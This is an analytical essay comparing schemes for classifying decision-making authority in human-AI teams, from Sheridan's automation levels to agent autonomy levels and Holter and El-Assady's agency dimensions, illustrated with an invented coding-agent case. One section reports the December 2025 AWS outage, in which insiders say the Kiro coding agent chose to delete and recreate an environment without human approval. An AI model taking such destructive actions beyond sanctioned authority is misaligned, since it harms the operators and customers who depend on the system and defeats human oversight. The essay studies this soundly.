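# Dimensions for classifying decision-making authority in human-AI teams

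## What is decision-making authority, and why classify it?

Decision-making authority is the recognised power to settle what a team does. In a human-AI team, software may hold some of that power. The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines such a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. This definition covers very different arrangements. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, describes hospitals where software flags anomalies and suggests diagnoses, and clinicians make the final decision. It also describes a workplace where the software made the decision and the staff had to explain it to customers. Researchers have proposed many schemes for describing such differences, based on who decides, how that can change during the work, or how large or small the decisions are.

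Authority consists of several powers, which different parties may hold. One party may be able to start an action, another to approve it, and a third to veto or override it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) describes authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and treats that permission as specific to each action. A software "critic" in a research system may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it. Doing the work also does not give a party the right to accept the result.

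### Authority and the words around it

Agency is the hardest of the neighbouring terms to define. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, use it to mean being in charge of how the work proceeds and responsible for its decisions, so the word covers both authority and responsibility. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, start from the intentional initiation of action and the felt experience of directing an outcome, but they define how people and AI divide agency in terms of decision-making authority. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, narrow agency to where authority over a decision lies, though they note that education researchers usually mean a learner's capacity to act intentionally towards goals. So in these three works, most claims about who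 has agency are claims about who has authority.

Control is the concrete means by which a party carries out its decisions, such as commands, settings, and edits. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from agency because a person can set the direction of the work while software makes all the changes.

Autonomy is what a machine can do unaided. The National Academies use the word only for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated, with some degree of self-government. Automation is broader and includes any device that performs a function without continuous input from an operator. Authority is what a machine is permitted to do, and *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, warns against equating delegated authority with autonomy. For example, a simple script that blocks every card payment above a limit has a good deal of authority, while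 a very capable agent may have none.

Responsibility means being answerable for a decision and its results. An organisation can assign it in advance as a duty or afterwards as blame, and may not assign it to whoever made the decision.

An outage at Amazon's cloud-computing division in December 2025 shows how much these can differ. Unnamed insiders told the Financial Times, GeekWire reports, that engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes to a system and that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment." The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly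 caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also said that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo reports that two people would normally have had to approve the agent's changes.

According to the insiders, the agent had control, since its commands carried out the deletion, and enough autonomy to choose a drastic remedy. Whether it had authority is harder to say. Its permissions allowed the deletion, but a permission is a computer setting, and authority requires someone to recognise it. The engineers involved apparently did, since a senior employee told the newspaper that they had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. The company apparently did not, since it called the permissions broader than expected. Responsibility went to the human user, who, if the insiders are right, was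 answerable for a choice that software made. Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the outage, but does not address in its statement who or what chose the deletion. The two accounts therefore conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the insiders describe who made the choice while Amazon addresses who should have been able to make it. The company later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which changes who may approve an action but not what the agent can do.

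Some organisations assign responsibility in advance. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance forbids AI agents to add the tag contributors use to certify that they have the legal right to submit their code. The human submitter must review everything the AI generated, add the tag and take full responsibility for the contribution, even if the AI made nearly all the choices in the code.

### A software team and its coding agent

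One invented case will serve to compare the schemes. A software team runs an online shop and works with a coding agent, a program built on a language model that can operate developers' tools as well as write text. Given a request, the agent proposes a plan, edits files, runs tests and can release the changed software to customers. Suppose customers report that discount codes fail at checkout, and a developer asks the agent to fix it. Before the shop works again, someone or something has to settle:

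- whether to fix the fault now or leave it until after the sale
- what counts as fixed (should a code that expired last night still work?)
- whether to patch the discount code or rewrite the checkout
- which files the agent may read and which it may change
- how to write each function
- whether to bring in an outside software library
- which tests to run and, when one fails, whether the code or the test is wrong
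- whether the change is good enough to join the shared code
- when to release it, and to how many customers at first
- whether to withdraw it if orders drop
- who may change the agent's permissions for any of this

The developer's request mentions almost none of these. This appears to be typical. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that the allocation of authority within an agent's workflow is often much less explicit than the outcome the user asked for. A user may authorise an agent to gather information but expect to keep the consequential decisions, without ever saying so.

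Software organisations answer the items on such a list differently. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) include several safety-critical organisations that confine AI to completing code inside components that people have defined. At another organisation, agents help write requirements, code and tests and analyse legal documents, while people mostly oversee the work. A third runs autonomous agents to reverse-engineer and modernise old systems but leaves high-stakes architectural decisions to people. A respondent from the car industry said AI had little authority over the architecture of a whole system, a moderate amount over building components, and a growing amount over reworking individual modules. These interviews suggest that an agent's authority often varies from one decision to another, even within one company.

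### Why authors want a classification

Holter and El-Assady begin by complaining that authors use "human-AI teaming", "hybrid intelligence" and "collaborative decision-making" interchangeably, although the systems they describe have different characteristics. The online shop would count as a human-AI team whether the agent only suggested edits or released software at night while nobody was awake. Researchers also use different terms for equivalent ideas, which keeps apart communities that are discussing the same thing. Zheng and colleagues find the same problem among AI systems for science. The developers of one system describe specialised agents, those of another describe agent roles and meetings, and those of a third describe modes of human intervention, so readers have to work out from the details which system leaves the most to the scientist.

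Loose labels spoil comparisons between results. To see how one research community handles this, Borchers and colleagues searched the proceedings of Learning at Scale, a conference on teaching large numbers of students through technology, for work on learner agency. Only one earlier paper had human learner agency in its title, and the other papers that the word "agency" turned up were about software agents. In the paper on learner agency, Xie and colleagues compared three versions of an environment for learning the programming language Python: high agency with information to guide the learner's choices, high agency without it, and low agency with it. More agency and information went with more engagement and motivation but did not improve learning, which Xie's team attributed to the burden of making the decisions.

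The reviewers then widened the search to four related terms. "Metacognitive control" returned nothing. "Learner control" returned one more paper, mainly about a system that matched tutoring to students, which gives the learner little to control. Most of the rest came from "self-directed learning" and "help-seeking". Of the ten studies they included, few theorised agency explicitly and none treated it as a distinct, measurable construct. Xie's team did vary how much choice learners had, so the reviewers presumably mean that no study measured who held authority over a decision separately from what learners then did or felt.

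Engagement is the usual stand-in for decision-making authority, and it can mislead badly. A student may click, answer and persist for a whole term while an algorithm picks every exercise. If one tutoring system raises completion rates and another does not, a reader cannot tell whether the difference came from the tutoring or from who chose the exercises unless both papers report who chose them. Borchers and colleagues reviewed ten papers from one conference, which is thin evidence for anything wider, and they say they kept the review narrow on purpose. Their search could also have missed a paper that spelled out who decided what but used none of their search terms. Still, Zhang and colleagues also call research on agency in human-AI co-creation (writing, drawing or designing with AI) fragmented, partly because empirical studies there tend to stay within a single setting.

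Designers have a more practical reason to classify authority, because they have to choose an arrangement. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine and reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to undo. This is sensible, but designers need more options than letting the agent act or making it wait for approval. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, an agent needs a way to determine when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, and it must allow for slow replies and actions already under way. If the shop's agent asks for permission to withdraw a faulty release while everyone is asleep, the team needs to have already decided what happens next. If a team never chooses an arrangement, the agent's default settings and its users' existing permissions determine one, which seems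 to be roughly what happened at Amazon.

Shared decisions also raise the question of who answers for the outcome. Borchers and colleagues imagine a student who follows a recommended sequence of courses and later finds that it has closed off other options. The student accepted the path, a model shaped the choice, a designer limited the alternatives and the institution wrote the rules. They add that European data-protection and AI law limits automated decision-making in high-risk settings, including education, so somebody has to specify which decisions are fully automatic and which a person reviews. The official right to decide can also differ from real influence over the decision, and Zheng and colleagues warn that people may end up responsible for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. Classifying the arrangement lets people agree on who was allowed to do what before they argue about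 blame, although it does not settle who is at fault. In the public dispute over the Amazon outage, people largely skipped this step.

### What a dimension is

In this literature, a dimension is a question you can ask about any system, with a fixed set of answers. Holter and El-Assady phrase their dimensions this way. One is "Who is adapting in the system?", with the answers human, AI or both. Another is how much guidance one party gives another, which can mean pointing out options, ranking them, or recommending a single one.

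The answers about guidance form an ordered scale because they run from less to more, but the answers about adapting do not. A system in which only the AI learns is neither higher nor lower than one in which only the person learns. Using an ordered scale assumes that any two systems can be ranked on it, which can be false. The best-known scale in the field is the level of automation, which the National Academies define as the amount of control or authority granted to the automation for a given task or function.

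The two questions above have three possible answers each, which gives nine combinations. A type such as "AI assistant" stands for one of these combinations or, more often, for several that are left unspecified. Types are convenient in conversation, but when two systems of the same type differ on the one answer that matters, the shared name hides the difference.

A good dimension has to separate systems that differ in ways that matter. A question that has the same answer for nearly every system doesn't help classify them, and one with forty possible answers puts every system in a class of its own. Holter and El-Assady describe their choice of dimensions as a trade-off between telling systems apart and staying general enough to show what similar ones have in common. They also rejected candidates that did not describe the system itself, such as the type of user. Whether users are experts or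 novices may explain why designers built in more guidance, but it is a fact about the setting.

Their exclusion makes sense for a scheme meant to describe systems. Under such a scheme, two companies whose coding agents have identical permissions get identical descriptions, even if veterans review the changes at one and beginners review them at the other. But someone predicting which company will have the worse outage would want to know how experienced the reviewers are.

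## How much can a single scale of autonomy levels say?

Levels of automation are much older than today's AI agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. An operator can steer every movement of an arm or leave some of the work to a computer, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possibilities in ten levels. Later authors usually repeat the scale in a wording from 2000. The table here paraphrases that wording, and its last column shows what is left to the person.

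| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | Which one to take, if any |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Which one to take, if any |
| 4 | Recommends one | Whether to follow it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Whether it happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Whether to stop it in time |
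| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing beforehand |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Nothing beforehand |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Nothing, perhaps without knowing it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

The right to decide passes to the computer in stages. Up to level 4 it only advises. At level 5 it acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action in time. The step from 5 to 6 is probably the largest change on the scale, because silence now counts as consent. Suppose the online shop's coding agent wants to withdraw a faulty release at three in the morning. At level 5 the release stays up until someone wakes and approves the withdrawal. At level 6, with a ten-minute window for a veto, the agent withdraws it at ten past three if nobody objects. The developer can stop the agent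 at either level, but at level 6 she has to be awake to do so.

At level 7 the person loses the veto too. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person gets to know, so the scale ranks authority over most of its range and access to information at the top. Someone who thinks authority requires approval will say it passes to the agent between levels 5 and 6, while someone who thinks a veto is enough will say it passes between levels 6 and 7. Two people can therefore agree that an agent is at level 6 and still disagree about who is in charge.

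### A separate level for each function

A single number also can't show that a machine helps more with some parts of a task than with others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. Designers then judge a proposed combination of levels mainly by how it affects the workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people involved.

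In the case of the broken discount codes, the agent collects error logs and customer complaints unprompted, so acquisition is highly automated. Analysis is too, because the agent traces the fault by itself to a line that compares dates in the wrong time zone. The choice of repair is at a low level, because the agent offers the developer two options and waits for her to pick one. It then makes the edit itself. A single level for this agent would be some sort of average, which would overstate the agent's autonomy in the choice, the part that matters most for authority.

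Two agents can also have the same average level and very different powers. One reads and analyses everything by itself, but the developer chooses the repair and types it in. The other waits for the developer to find and explain the fault, then chooses a repair and releases it. Each has two automatic functions and two manual ones, but only the second agent can break the shop on its own. Even with three levels per function, there are 81 possible profiles, which a single scale must reduce to a handful of positions.

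The four-function model is a clear improvement on a single scale and takes little extra effort to apply. Its remaining weakness is that the functions affect each other. An agent that presents only two of three possible repairs has ruled out the third, although the model classifies its work as only analysing information.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

Scales of this kind have spread well beyond undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering body, as proof that both regulation and industry practice can be based on a scale. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role.

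| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | Controls the design must include | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent helps on demand | User-managed planning; invocation or approval before actions | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both do tasks | Handover of control in either direction; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa |
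| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of it and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to gather feedback richer than a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does it all, but asks when stuck or before consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Manus, Devin |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does it all | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

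To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues keep the agent, its tools and the request the same. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, she decides to look for reports first and datasets later, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, which she edits directly, and she does the data analysis herself. At level 3, the agent asks what she wants from the report, but she can no longer edit the plan and has to ask the agent to change it. At level 4, the agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and returns to her when it needs a password or her confirmation that the report will be a casual document in bullet points. At level 5, she gets a finished report and a log of what the agent did.

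Because only the design changed, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This is closer to authority than to the usual sense of autonomy, which is what a machine can do unaided. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, keep the usual sense and treat autonomy as one of five dimensions that make a system more or less of an agent.

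The five roles are easy to understand, and users seem to need the help. Lassiter and Bent describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. The order of the roles is less convincing, because the levels don't always differ in the same way. Levels 1 and 4 both involve approval and differ in how many actions need it. At level 1 the agent may act only when the user invokes it or agrees, while at level 4 it asks about consequential actions. The user must be able to take over the agent's work at level 2, but might be unable to at level 3. On the 1978 scale, a level 4 agent would occupy at least two positions, level 5 for the actions that need approval and level 7 or higher for the rest. The user's authority then depends on her list of conditions, which can be long or nearly empty without changing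 the level.

The level also does not reflect how much an agent can affect. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but processes figures all day without supervision. This agent can have more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback.

Feng and colleagues propose a test for an agent's level, but it measures ability at least as much as design. A tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with more and more help, starting with approvals and rejections, until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. A weak agent that its developers intend to run unsupervised could therefore be rated level 2 because it keeps failing. Feng and colleagues also want outside bodies to issue certificates that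 cap the level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. To set that cap, a certifier would want to know what the design permits, whatever the agent's success rate.

Liu and colleagues show how a risk officer might use the scale. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. But they also score twelve other dimensions, including how far the agent's decisions reach, whether anyone can undo its actions and how sensitive its data are, and a single high score is enough to put the agent in the top tier. A level 1 assistant with access to regulated data can therefore rank as high risk. This seems right to me, since even a very autonomous agent poses little risk if its powers are trivial, but it means the level is a poor guide by itself. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that, on their own scale, a level 4 agent that can earn money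 after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does so alone.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, number their levels in the opposite direction. Their Human Agency Scale runs from H1, where the AI handles a task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where the task needs continuous human involvement. They asked 1,500 workers which level they wanted for tasks in their own jobs and asked AI experts which level was feasible. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership, and workers often wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

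These findings concern involvement, not authority. A worker who asks for an equal partnership might want a veto, or she might just want interesting work. Her request doesn't specify whose decision should stand when she and the software disagree.

### A scale numbered from both ends

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes tasks that a person and an AI do together along eight dimensions. One of these is decision-making authority, or who holds the right to decide. One party is the decision-maker and the other is the contributor. The scale has 20 levels, ten for each possible decision-maker, and the two sets of ten are numbered in opposite directions.

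| Contributor's part in the decision | Level if the human decides | Level if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Offers many options | 10 | 1 |
| Offers a few options | 9 | 2 |
| Offers one option | 8 | 3 |
| Must approve | 7 | 4 |
| Can veto | 6 | 5 |
| Learns of the decision | 5 | 6 |
| Learns of it on request | 4 | 7 |
| Learns of it if the decision-maker chooses | 3 | 8 |
| Does not learn of it | 2 | 9 |
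| Gives no assistance | 1 | 10 |

On the human side, the number measures augmentation, so 10 stands for the most help from the AI and 1 for none. On the AI side, it measures automation, so 1 stands for the most human involvement and 10 for none. The two numbers in each row always add up to 11. "Level 5" can therefore mean either that a person decides and tells the machine, or that the AI decides and a person can veto the decision.

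Using a single scale of autonomy levels, Doshi and Moore can separate cases that a loose label such as "AI in a call centre" would merge. They compare two call-centre studies that the scale places far apart. In one, by Jia and colleagues, an AI voice agent phoned people to gauge their interest in a financial product, with no human intervention at that stage. In the other, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, software suggested replies to human staff, who chose whether to follow them.

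The order of the levels is harder to defend. When a person is the decision-maker, an AI that has to approve her decision is at level 7, below an AI that gives her a list of options at level 10, even though only the approving AI can block her. Doshi and Moore appear to rank them this way because they don't count approving or vetoing a decision as input into it. So the ranking reflects how much the contributor puts in, which is useful to know but isn't the same as authority. The three kinds of advice are also in an unexpected order. The 1978 scale ranks a single recommendation above a long list, because it leaves the person less to choose from. Doshi and Moore give the long list their highest augmentation level, yet label it "low-level decision support".

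Doshi and Moore's most consequential choice is to classify human approval under AI decision rights. An agent that cannot release anything until the developer agrees then counts as the decision-maker, and the developer counts as a contributor. This puts the shift from human to AI authority between levels 4 and 5 of the older scale, earlier than if one goes by approval or by the veto. Doshi and Moore write that their augmentation side overlaps with the older levels, but going by the wording, only the first four levels match that side, and the other six match the automation side. I think the classification is a mistake if authority includes the power to approve, as it usually does in organisations. For example, a manager who signs off every purchase is not an assistant to the people who propose the purchases. The classification could also distort statistics, because a company whose agents ask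 before every release could report that AI makes all its release decisions, or none of them, depending on which scale it used.

### Two flying systems at the same level

The National Academies list the level of automation as one of several features of a human-AI team. They treat the timing of control and its granularity (how specific a person's instructions have to be) as separate features.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in US Air Force fighters takes over the flight controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In playbook control, which researchers have studied for groups of drones, an operator delegates by calling a "play", a preset pattern of behaviour for reaching a goal, and can restrict how the automation carries it out. The automation selects the remaining details. While flying the aircraft, each system selects and performs manoeuvres without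 waiting for approval, so level 7 fits both if each also keeps the human informed.

But the people in charge are in very different positions. The pilot has authority over the aircraft until an emergency, when the system determines when to take it. The drone operator hands over authority by calling the play, so she knows when it moves. She has also set the goal and perhaps some of the method, whereas the pilot gives no instructions for the escape manoeuvre. A training officer who knew only that both systems were at level 7 could not tell whether to prepare people for a sudden takeover or teach them to give good instructions.

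Adding levels would not fix this, because neither difference puts one system above the other.

### The dispute over levels

Some critics want to abandon levels altogether. The National Academies name Dekker and Woods (2002), Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), and the Defense Science Board (2012), which advises the US Department of Defense. According to the National Academies, these critics argue that the taxonomies lack a scientific basis, are not useful, assume a fixed division of work, and treat people and machines as substitutes for each other.

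The last and deepest criticism is that an ordered scale makes work look like a list of jobs that designers can move from the person to the machine one at a time. At level 1, the shop's developer reads the code, finds the fault and writes the repair. At level 5, the agent does all this and she approves the result, which requires her to judge code she didn't write, for a fault she didn't trace, probably with the agent's own summary as her main evidence. She had no such task at level 1. The agent doesn't do quite what she did either. While looking for the fault, she might have wondered whether last night's expired code should still work, and asked a colleague. If automating one part of the work changes all the other parts, designers should ask how the person and the machine will depend on each other before dividing tasks between them. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich later developed this question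 into a method of analysis.

Shneiderman (2020) disputes a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and recommends high levels of both. The shop's agent could write, test and release software by itself while the developer sets its spending limit, watches each release and can reverse it with one command. A scale with the human at one end and the machine at the other cannot represent this arrangement. In fairness, the older scale's upper levels describe what happens before an action and soon after it, while much of the developer's control here comes from limits she set weeks earlier.

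Kaber and Endsley both replied in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they argue that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning by listing the ways people and machines can share control of a function. Levels also let researchers study systematically how automation affects people's awareness, workload and performance, and link those effects to cognitive theory. They add that the level can change during the work, and that designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they like the vocabulary of levels.

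The first and last of these replies seem correct to me, and they are enough to show that levels are useful. The reply about change over time also answers the objection about fixed allocation, since a team can work at level 5 by day and level 6 by night. But it requires adding a rule for who changes the level and under what conditions, because no level from 1 to 10 includes one.

Whether the scientific criticisms hold is less settled than the National Academies suggest by calling them "refuted". (Endsley chaired the committee that wrote their report.) Kaber, one of the two defenders, apparently shares a good part of the doubt. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a response to him, agree with much of his critical view of the evidence. They say he proposes that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves what they call a frustrating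 gap between prediction and observation. All three want broader models, tested on the problems of real operating environments.

The criticism that these scales treat automation as a mere substitute for human work is unfair to at least some of the people who built them. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. The criticism is fairer when aimed at the format, which records who does each task but not how the rest of the work changes. Doshi and Moore's table is the clearest recent example because it swaps the human and the AI while keeping the same ten roles. "AI approval" and "human approval" share a row, although they can fail in different ways. An automated check that blocks faulty changes will treat the fortieth request like the first, but it may not detect that the test itself is wrong. A developer might notice the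 faulty test, at least early in the day, but by the fortieth request she may be approving without reading, a danger that Feng and colleagues raise about their own level 4.

The National Academies still ask for research into how people and AI share functions at intermediate levels, so the scale most needs detail in the middle. If the shop's developer learns that her agent is at level 5, she knows it will ask before it acts, but she still has to find out which actions it will ask about and whether that can change overnight.

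## What do distribution and allocation describe?

Holter and El-Assady use separate dimensions for who holds authority and how the parties come to hold it. The first, agency distribution, describes which parties the system allows to make decisions, and it can be human, AI or mixed. "Human" and "AI" mean fully manual and fully automated work. "Mixed" covers everything in between, provided that a person and an AI can each take control at some point.

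The second dimension, agency allocation, is either pre-determined or negotiated. In a pre-determined system, fixed criteria, usually built in by the developers, determine who is in charge. In a negotiated system, the roles are open at the start and the parties settle them as they work.

Their example of pre-determined allocation is a car that a person drives in the city and the AI drives on the highway. Only one of them drives at any moment, but the distribution is mixed because it describes the whole system. The allocation is pre-determined because the rule for switching control stays the same, even though control itself changes hands. It would be negotiated if the driver and the AI worked out on the way who should drive. For instance, the car might report that heavy rain is blocking its cameras, and the driver might reply that she is too tired to take over.

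Pre-determined and negotiated allocation can be hard to distinguish, because designers must also set the conditions of a negotiation in advance. One test is whether someone who knows the car's design and the road could tell who is driving at any given point. If so, the allocation is pre-determined. It is negotiated if that person would also need to know what the driver and the car have done on that trip.

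### How Holter and El-Assady built the scheme

The two agency dimensions belong to a model with nine dimensions. Four others describe interaction (why the parties communicate, how much guidance they receive, what that guidance is about, and what kind of feedback they give), and three describe adaptation (who learns, what they learn, and how).

Holter and El-Assady searched the literature since 2010 for terms such as "human-AI teaming" and "mixed-initiative", which describes systems in which either the person or the software can take the lead. They also went through the proceedings of several conferences by hand. They collected every property that the conceptual papers used to describe human-AI collaboration, merged the duplicates and dropped those that described only the setting. They then tried the list on some real systems and pruned it again, which left 17 dimensions in five categories.

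Holter and El-Assady then interviewed nine researchers for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most worked in visual analytics (the analysis of data through interactive graphics), explainable AI or language processing. The interviewees first described collaborative systems they knew and broke them down into properties. The interviewer then showed them the model's broad categories and one sample dimension, and helped them turn their properties into dimensions. The interviewees saw the full draft of the model only at the end. Holter and El-Assady revised the draft after each of the first four interviews. They showed the same revised draft to the other five interviewees and dealt with those five sets of comments together afterwards.

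The interviewees generally agreed with the two agency dimensions, but this is weak support. They had seen agency distribution as the sample dimension before they finished proposing their own, and the interviewer argued against some of their criticisms. Their suggestions from before they saw the full draft are probably better evidence of what the scheme lacks. All nine worked in computing, so nobody who runs aircraft, hospital wards or online shops tested the dimensions.

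### Three systems on the two dimensions

Holter and El-Assady tried their finished model on three published systems. *Learning Contextualized User Preferences for Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Topic Model Refinement* (Sperrle, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) describes software for improving a topic model, which sorts documents into topics by the words they contain. *Podium* (Wall, Das and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool for ranking the rows of a table, such as football teams or films. *ProtoSteer* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that lets experts correct a neural network for sequences, such as computer logs, by editing its prototypes, or representative examples.

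| System | What the AI does | What the person does | Distribution | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-model refinement | Suggests changes to the topics | Accepts, rejects or ignores them, or makes her own | Mixed | Negotiated |
| Podium | Infers her priorities from a few examples and ranks everything | Ranks the examples and triggers each step | Mixed | Pre-determined |
| ProtoSteer | Generates prototypes | Adds, removes or changes them | Human | Does not apply |

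Holter and El-Assady call the topic-model system mixed because its AI agents start to carry out changes automatically once they have learned the analyst's preferences. They call the allocation negotiated because it depends on how the parties have interacted. But as Sperrle and colleagues describe their system, an agent's change takes effect only if the analyst accepts it. Each of the six agents proposes one kind of change, such as merging two similar topics or splitting one, and shows a preview. If the analyst ignores a suggestion while ten more documents arrive, the software rejects it. One stated design goal is that "users must remain in control of the refinement process". Changes took effect without anyone's approval only in a separate experiment, where the researchers accepted every suggestion automatically to test what the agents had learned.

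These agents are at about level 5 on the 1978 scale, and silence counts as refusal. The distribution is human if it is judged by who decides what happens to the topics. The difference more likely comes from the several meanings of being "in charge" than from unfamiliarity with the system, since El-Assady co-wrote both papers. The agents decide when to make a suggestion, and they learn this from the analyst's responses. In a study with four users, one person kept rejecting unwanted suggestions to teach the agents, while another let them expire to avoid teaching the agents anything wrong. This is a kind of negotiation over who proposes a change, but the analyst keeps the power to approve it.

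In Podium, the user drags a few rows into the order she prefers and presses a button. The software then calculates the column weights that best reproduce her order. She presses a second button to apply these weights to the whole table, and she can adjust them by hand or return to the last saved state. Holter and El-Assady call the distribution mixed because the software does the modelling automatically, and the allocation pre-determined because the design fixes when each party is in control. The allocation label is easy to accept, since anyone who knows the design can tell whose step comes next.

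The distribution is less certain, because the software does nothing until the user presses a button. Still, it makes a few decisions for her. If no set of weights fits all her placements, it overrides some of them, which one early tester said was like "having an argument with the model". If she has marked fewer than five rows, it also uses neighbouring rows as evidence, as though she had judged them too.

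Holter and El-Assady classify ProtoSteer as "human" because the expert coordinates the whole operation. But as in the topic-model system, the software offers material and the person decides what to keep. They concede that a finer scale would describe it better, perhaps with a value such as "AI-in-the-loop".

It is hard to find one criterion that produces all three answers. If an AI has agency whenever it can start something unprompted, the topic-model system is mixed but Podium is human. If it has agency whenever its output can take effect without item-by-item approval, Podium is mixed but the topic-model system is human. The answers match the titles of the original papers, which include "mixed-initiative" for the two systems coded as mixed but not for ProtoSteer. With three cases this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a coder should check what each party can do before accepting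 the developers' label.

ProtoSteer has no value for allocation because the second question arises only if the first answer is "mixed". Where one party has all the agency, there is nothing to share out during the work. Three answers to one question and two to the other would normally give six combinations, but here only four remain:

- human
- AI
- mixed and pre-determined
- mixed and negotiated

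A mistake about a system's distribution can therefore affect whether it has an allocation at all. If the topic-model system's distribution is really human, it has no allocation, and none of the three systems is negotiated.

"Mixed" also covers a wide range. A coding agent that may choose only variable names and one that may release software at night are both mixed and pre-determined if fixed permissions govern them. Holter and El-Assady suggest adding values such as "human-in-the-loop" between the extremes, but warn that anyone applying them would need a clear definition of each. More values would help describe how much each party decides, but not how large or small the decisions are. Zhang and colleagues later added granularity as a further dimension for this.

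### Why negotiation is hard to build

Negotiation is attractive because a fixed rule suits only the situations its designers foresaw, but negotiation needs rules too. Suppose the online shop's developer and her coding agent have to agree on who repairs the checkout. The designers must already have specified how the agent makes an offer, how long it waits for a reply, and what happens if both claim the job or neither does. These rules may be harder to write than a fixed rule about who is in charge.

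Giving each job to whoever would do it better would ideally require a quantifiable objective function, a formula that turns the quality of the outcome into a number, as Holter and El-Assady point out. Most analytical tasks have several conflicting goals, so the choice of formula is partly a matter of preference. In the shop, the agent might repair the checkout sooner, while the developer might leave code that is easier to maintain. Someone has to decide how much an hour of lost sales is worth before either can be called better suited to the job.

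Sperrle and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, people liked topic models optimised for standard quality measures less than models that had not been optimised. Their newer agents learned from a user's choices instead. To test these agents, the researchers showed eight people unfinished models and asked whether they would merge topics, split one, reinsert one or do nothing. The agents predicted the choice in 35% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure was 56% for the three computer scientists in the group, and the agents had been trained by a computer scientist. The sample is tiny, but the gap is consistent with the agents having learned one profession's idea of a good model. If so, a negotiation based on their scores would favour that profession from the start.

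Even a perfect score for a job would not be enough to decide who should do it, because the best-suited party may have something better to do. The developer might repair the checkout slightly better than the agent, but if only she can phone the payment company, the agent should probably do the repair. Holter and El-Assady call this the opportunity cost. To account for it, the system needs to know what else each party could be doing, which usually means knowing about work outside the system. Holter and El-Assady leave a systematic way of negotiating agency to future research.

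### Who assigns agency, and when?

The interviewees most often wanted to add two questions: who decides on agency, and when. Holter and El-Assady left both out.

They omit the first question because, they say, in most systems the system itself assigns agency, so the answer is implied. If that were true, the question would separate few systems. But "the system" is a poor answer even for the car. Its software may hand over control at the start of the highway, but it does so by applying a rule that a manufacturer set and can change.

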